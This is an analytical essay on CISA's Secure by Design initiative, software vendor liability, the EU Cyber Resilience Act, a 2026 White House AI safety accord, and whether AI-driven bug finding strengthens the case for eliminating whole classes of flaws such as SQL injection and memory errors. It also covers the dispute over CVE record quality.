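Cable left CISA in January 2025, and Lord and Lauren Zabierek followed in April. Bridget Bean, the acting director, told CyberScoop that the agency's approaches to Secure by Design would evolve but that it remained firmly committed to the principles. By June, Kirk Lawrence was the initiative's program manager. Edwards (2025) reports in *CISA’s Kirk Lawrence on Secure by Design Framework* that Lawrence was preparing talking points to help project owners win over senior executives. He called "executive buy-in" one of the first steps, using a phrase that Lord and his co-authors had objected to two years earlier.

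Lord and Zabierek were openly unsure about the program's future. The description of *Secure by Design*, a 2025 discussion with Roberts, Zabierek and Lord, includes the question "Is it dead?" Lord had said when he resigned that the movement had become bigger than CISA. But a pledge that relies on publicity needs somebody to keep asking companies for their reports, and the three people who had led that work were gone.

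### Liability and regulation

Lord credits regulation with part of the improvement in cars, but he doesn't appear to have publicly backed a particular software law. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration promised legislation to make vendors liable for insecure software, with a "safe harbor" to protect those that developed it securely. In the invented example, making the vendor pay even a fifth of its customers' $10 million in losses would raise its cost from the defect to $2.5 million, making the $2 million fix cheaper.

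In a real case, a court would have to decide how much of the damage was the vendor's fault when a criminal carried out the attack and the customer may have ignored a patch. It would also need a standard for careful development. On a Lawfare podcast, Eugenia Lostri suggested CISA's definitions as a baseline for what secure by design means, but the main one is only that products should "reasonably" protect customers.

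Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agrees that end users are badly placed to carry the burden of security but thinks lawsuits are the wrong remedy. He prefers process transparency, which means having vendors disclose how they develop their software. Their process is easier to check than security itself, but checking it measures effort rather than the outcomes Lord calls for in his first principle.

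The European Union chose regulation, in the form of the Cyber Resilience Act. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) reports that the Act requires manufacturers to follow secure-by-design principles, assess risks and supply security updates for at least five years. As adopted in 2024, the Act makes manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities from September 2026 and meet most of their other duties from December 2027. Nobody can yet say whether it prevents more break-ins than a pledge does. An AI model inside a software product would presumably fall under the same duties as the rest of the product, but it is less clear whether the Act covers a chatbot that people use only through a website.

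Kemper found no general equivalent in the United States as of September 2025. She also warns that companies can fake compliance by having AI write their risk assessments and technical documents. A binding law therefore needs inspectors who look at the product as well as the paperwork.

### The White House accord

The leading AI developers have since made voluntary commitments too. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Of these, only Google had also signed CISA's pledge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

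Deadlines for the accord were set on December 3. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

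Outside auditors are a clear improvement on the pledge, which nobody verifies, and board reviews resemble Lord's third principle. Six developers are also much easier to watch than hundreds of thousands of software suppliers, so in this respect advanced AI is more like the car industry than like the rest of software.

The order of the deadlines is odd, though, because the companies must hire auditors before the control standards are due. They also choose their own auditors, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the findings would help, since customers and rival auditors could then check them. "Model safety" is also a different subject from customer security. An auditor could approve a developer's controls on dangerous models without testing whether its AI office assistant shows an intern the complaint files.

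The accord is still nonbinding, but the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. CISA's voluntary guidance could also have led to binding rules. In October 2023, Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* described it as a first step in the Biden administration's push for vendor liability, but two years later the United States still had no general law on the security of software products.

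## Does AI that finds and writes software flaws strengthen Lord's case?

Laws and pledges can push vendors to prevent flaws only if vendors know how. Lord thinks vendors have known for years how to prevent many of the most common flaws. Lord, Cable and Zabierek made this argument in *Categorically Unsafe Software*, a CISA post from May 2024. They want vendors to remove whole classes of defect instead of repairing defects one at a time.

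They take the idea partly from aviation, where investigators look past the immediate cause of an accident to pilot training, maintenance and cockpit design. A software vendor would similarly group its defects by root cause, check whether each group is growing or shrinking, and change its tools so programmers can no longer make the mistake. The post cites a Google paper that traces repeated defects to the tools and practices a company gives its programmers. If Google is right, training programmers to be more careful may not be the best remedy.

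### SQL injection, a cheap class to remove

SQL injection shows the difference between fixing a defect and removing its class. The unsafe version of a customer search pastes the visitor's text into the database command:

```
"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types `Ann`, the database returns customers called Ann. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command becomes:

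```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. The parameterized version sends the text separately:

```
execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The database now searches for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1`, and presumably finds nobody.

Rewriting that line fixes one defect. But if a product contains 2,000 such queries and its programmers get 99.5% of them right, ten are still open to attack, and an attacker may need only one. To remove the whole class of defect, the vendor could give its programmers a database library that accepts only commands written out in full in the source code. A programmer who forgets the rule then gets an error message instead of shipping a vulnerability. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a column, so a page that lets visitors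 choose how to sort a table still needs a fixed list of permitted columns.

### Memory safety, an expensive one

In the older languages C and C++, the programmer is largely responsible for keeping a program within the memory it has reserved. If the program reserves room for 100 characters and copies in 150, the last 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes take over the program.

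Lord collected figures on these errors in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, a CISA post of September 2023. The errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which Microsoft assigned CVE records each year, about 70% of serious security bugs in Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser), and 32 of 34 critical or high-severity bugs in an analysis by Mozilla. Google's Project Zero team studied 58 zero-days from one year (flaws that attackers used before the vendor knew of them), and 39 involved memory corruption. These companies rely heavily on C and C++, so the figures don't describe all software.

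Lord writes that decades of training, code scanners and other partial defenses have not been enough. He wants companies to investigate processors that catch memory errors, and languages that prevent programmers from making them. Most modern languages already do this, but none matched C's speed until Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015. Lord lets the remedy vary by product, but he asks each company to publish a roadmap with details such as the date after which it will write new components in a memory-safe language.

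Rewriting a large product can take years and a great deal of money, as Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) points out. Google's experience with Android suggests a cheaper approach, which is to write more of the new code in memory-safe languages and leave much of the old code alone. As Google did this, memory errors fell from 76% of the serious vulnerabilities reported in Android in 2019 to 35% in 2022. Google cautions that this is a correlation, but the drop is what one would expect if Lord is right.

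### Do attackers still rely on old flaws?

Lord and his co-authors found that most of the 13 defects MITRE had called "unforgivable" in 2007 still appeared in some form in its 2023 analysis of "stubborn weaknesses". Like Easterly's comparison, this shows that these classes of defect survived, but not whether they became rarer.

CISA's review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 (October 2023 to September 2025), published in August 2026, has better evidence because it covers flaws that attackers used. CISA compared the root-cause labels in CVE records with its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) gives the sample size as 14,234 CVE records for the first year and 30,517 for the second. The catalog of exploited flaws grew from 1,185 entries to 1,422 over the same period.

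Of the exploited flaws, 41.5% belonged to "stubborn" classes, which have been on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) applies the figure to the "unforgivable" defects of 2007, probably by mistake. For those defects, Help Net Security and Gale both report a different CISA finding, that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have counted as unforgivable.

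The 41.5% figure supports Lord, with some qualifications. Stubborn classes are by definition widespread, so attackers would be expected to use them often. CISA's catalog also misses a lot of exploitation. The security company VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalog. The most frequent weakness in the review, "improper input validation", is also much vaguer than SQL injection. A vendor can't remove it by changing one library, because what counts as valid input differs from program to program.

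The comparison does help vendors decide where to start. Lagonsin quotes Sachin Kode of the security company ArmorCode, who notes that cross-site scripting, a way of planting malicious code in a web page, is very common in the published records but ranks near the bottom among flaws that attackers exploit. Memory errors and command injection rank much higher. A vendor that removed its most frequently reported class of flaw might therefore protect its customers less than it expected.

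### The dispute over CVE records

This analysis is possible only if the records give root causes. Each record should carry a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of coding errors, and an identifier for the affected product. Suppose a vendor publishes 100 records and 60 have no CWE code. If ten of the other 40 are SQL injection, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 70, so nobody can tell whether the vendor is improving. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, which Lord co-wrote, calls these records a vital source of data on how common each defect is for software makers.

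In January 2026 Lord published a "CVE Quality-by-Design Manifesto", arguing that the CVE program had spent nearly a decade expanding and should now concentrate on quality. Almost 500 organizations can issue records, and many publish incomplete ones, which the US government then pays staff and contractors to repair. Lord wants to hold the issuers responsible. He also wants software companies to become issuers for their own products, and the CVE system to define a good record and block bad ones. This applies Secure by Design to data, since whoever creates the record usually knows the defect best and can fill in the fields most easily.

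Brian Martin, who works on the vulnerability database VulnDB and blogs as Jericho, replied within days in *Bob's "CVE Quality-by-Design Manifesto"*. He agrees that bad records waste time and lead to breaches, and he accepts most of Lord's principles. His main objection is to the order of responsibility in Lord's call to action, which starts with the issuers and software companies and puts the CVE program third. Martin would put the program first, because MITRE, which runs it, sets the standard for everyone else and rarely enforces its own rules.

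He also thinks Lord leaves out much of the damage. By his estimate, well over 100,000 existing records lack adequate descriptions or essential data, and better rules for new records won't repair them. The catalog is missing hundreds of thousands of other vulnerabilities, which he attributes to MITRE waiting for people to report them. Some vendors have refused to become issuers because of the work involved.

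Martin works on an alternative to the CVE catalog, so he has an interest in its failure, but he is probably right about who must act first. Lord tells software makers not to blame customers who misuse an unsafe product. By the same reasoning, a system that accepts a record without a product name is partly to blame for the omission. Lord's proposal to block bad records would also require the program to act before the issuers do.

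CISA published its own plan for a "Quality Era" in September 2026. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck as saying that CISA could already measure many of its proposed indicators but doesn't publish them. AI may not fill the gaps soon. At a July forum (CVE Program, 2026), Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which language models were better at noticing vulnerable code than at assigning it the right CWE. AI could therefore add records faster than it adds reliable root causes.

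### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

CISA intended its review as a baseline from before AI-enabled discovery became widespread. By mid-September 2026, the CVE program had published more than 67,000 records that year, compared with 48,185 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 94,000. VulnCheck attributes part of the growth to AI and reports increases of 563% for Chrome and 157% for Mozilla over the previous year.

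Organizations have not kept up with repairs. Verizon found that they had fully fixed about a quarter of the flaws they detected from CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, and were taking longer to do it (reported in Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

Cable (2026), a former colleague of Lord's, argues more fully than Lord has that AI bug-finding strengthens the case for prevention. In *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, he says AI models already find vulnerabilities better than he does, and he has reported hundreds. But nearly all the flaws they find belong to familiar classes. A vendor that removes a class is therefore protected against flaws in that class that nobody has found yet, including those a better model would find next year. Cable now runs a company that sells security for AI coding, but his argument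 doesn't depend on its product.

Lord co-led a polling session at the July forum, where participants reported sharply higher workloads and limited relief from automation. The notes do not include his own opinions. The Cloud Security Alliance lists him among the contributors and reviewers of its April 2026 paper on an "AI vulnerability storm". In Jericho's *Anthropic Mythos and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (2026), Martin counted 73 reviewers for the 28-page paper, so the credit is weak evidence that Lord agrees with any particular line.

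Some speakers at the forum rejected the alarm. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", said a longer catalog of flaws mostly means that people are getting better at finding and documenting them, and that only a small fraction of the flaws need urgent action. CISA's figures fit this view, since its sample of CVE records more than doubled while its catalog of exploited flaws grew by 20%, but they predate the common use of AI to find flaws. Many AI reports are duplicates or wrong, and open-source volunteers still have to read them.

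### Could AI repair the code instead?

If AI can find flaws quickly, it may also fix them quickly, and Easterly has argued that it could repair code at scale. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still review them. He added that engineers can spend longer debating whether attackers could exploit a flaw than it would take to fix it.

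A vendor can keep its backlog of flaws from growing by preventing flaws or by fixing them faster. Suppose it can fix 100 flaws a month and AI tools begin to find 150. After a year, 600 known flaws remain unfixed. If the vendor eliminates the classes of flaw that account for 40% of the total, the tools find only 90 a month and the backlog stops growing. It also stops growing if AI instead raises the vendor's capacity to 200 fixes a month, without any prevention.

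Customers are better off in the first case. Even if the vendor bundles its fixes into one monthly update, a customer who is a month late is exposed to 150 publicly known flaws instead of 90. Fast repair therefore doesn't remove the burden that Lord wants to lift from customers. The objection is weaker for cloud services, where the vendor installs the fix for everyone. Capital One's experience is closer to this, because a bank that repairs its own systems doesn't have to wait for customers to install the fixes.

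Products that nobody maintains are harder to secure. Daniel Larson of CISA told the forum that AI tools are finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should issue the CVE record. An AI system could write a patch for such a product, but somebody still has to check it, publish it and persuade users to install it. It is also too late to prevent the flaws in these products, so the practical answer is usually to replace them.

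AI could also make prevention cheaper. Cable would rather spend money on rewriting critical open-source libraries in Rust than on patching them repeatedly. If AI does much of the rewriting, cost, the strongest objection to memory safety, matters less. The new code would need testing, because a program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong answer.

### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI also writes much of the software that will need protecting. Cable cites BaxBench, a test by researchers at ETH Zurich and UC Berkeley, in which even the best models introduced vulnerabilities about 20 to 40% of the time. The test covers only backend programs, which run on a server, and results depend on the model and on how much the prompt says about security, so the range is not the chance that any given piece of AI-written code is vulnerable. Newer models may do better.

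Even if AI halves the number of flaws per thousand lines, the total rises by half if companies produce three times as much code. Removing a whole class of flaws still works well at that volume, because a library that rejects unsafe database commands does so whether a person or a model wrote them.

The argument applies less well to the mistakes Cable now sees among his customers. These are increasingly errors of context, such as letting the wrong employee open a file, which a model makes because it lacks information about the company's rules. Default-deny controls guard against a missing check but not an incorrect one. Prompt injection also limits the argument, because nobody yet knows how to prevent it as a class.

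### Who has to follow good practice?

Most of the attackers in CISA's review were opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for exposed, known flaws. AI lets them automate that work and do more of it. But basic security failures made most of the break-ins possible, according to the summary in *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026), so good practice could presumably have prevented many of them.

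This could be an argument against Lord if good practice means that customers should patch faster and replace old products sooner. The review gives some support to that reading, since its examples of basic failures are poor patching and the use of unsupported products. But it also names input validation and memory errors as the most reliable ways for attackers to get in, and normally only the software's maker can remove those.

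Even the customer's share depends on what the vendor has done. A small firm has fewer patches to install if the vendor ships fewer flaws, and it may miss none if updates install automatically. A hospital may not be able to allow automatic updates on a scanner used on patients, so its staff must schedule them. The hospital also has to decide when to replace an old machine, although the vendor decided how long to support it.
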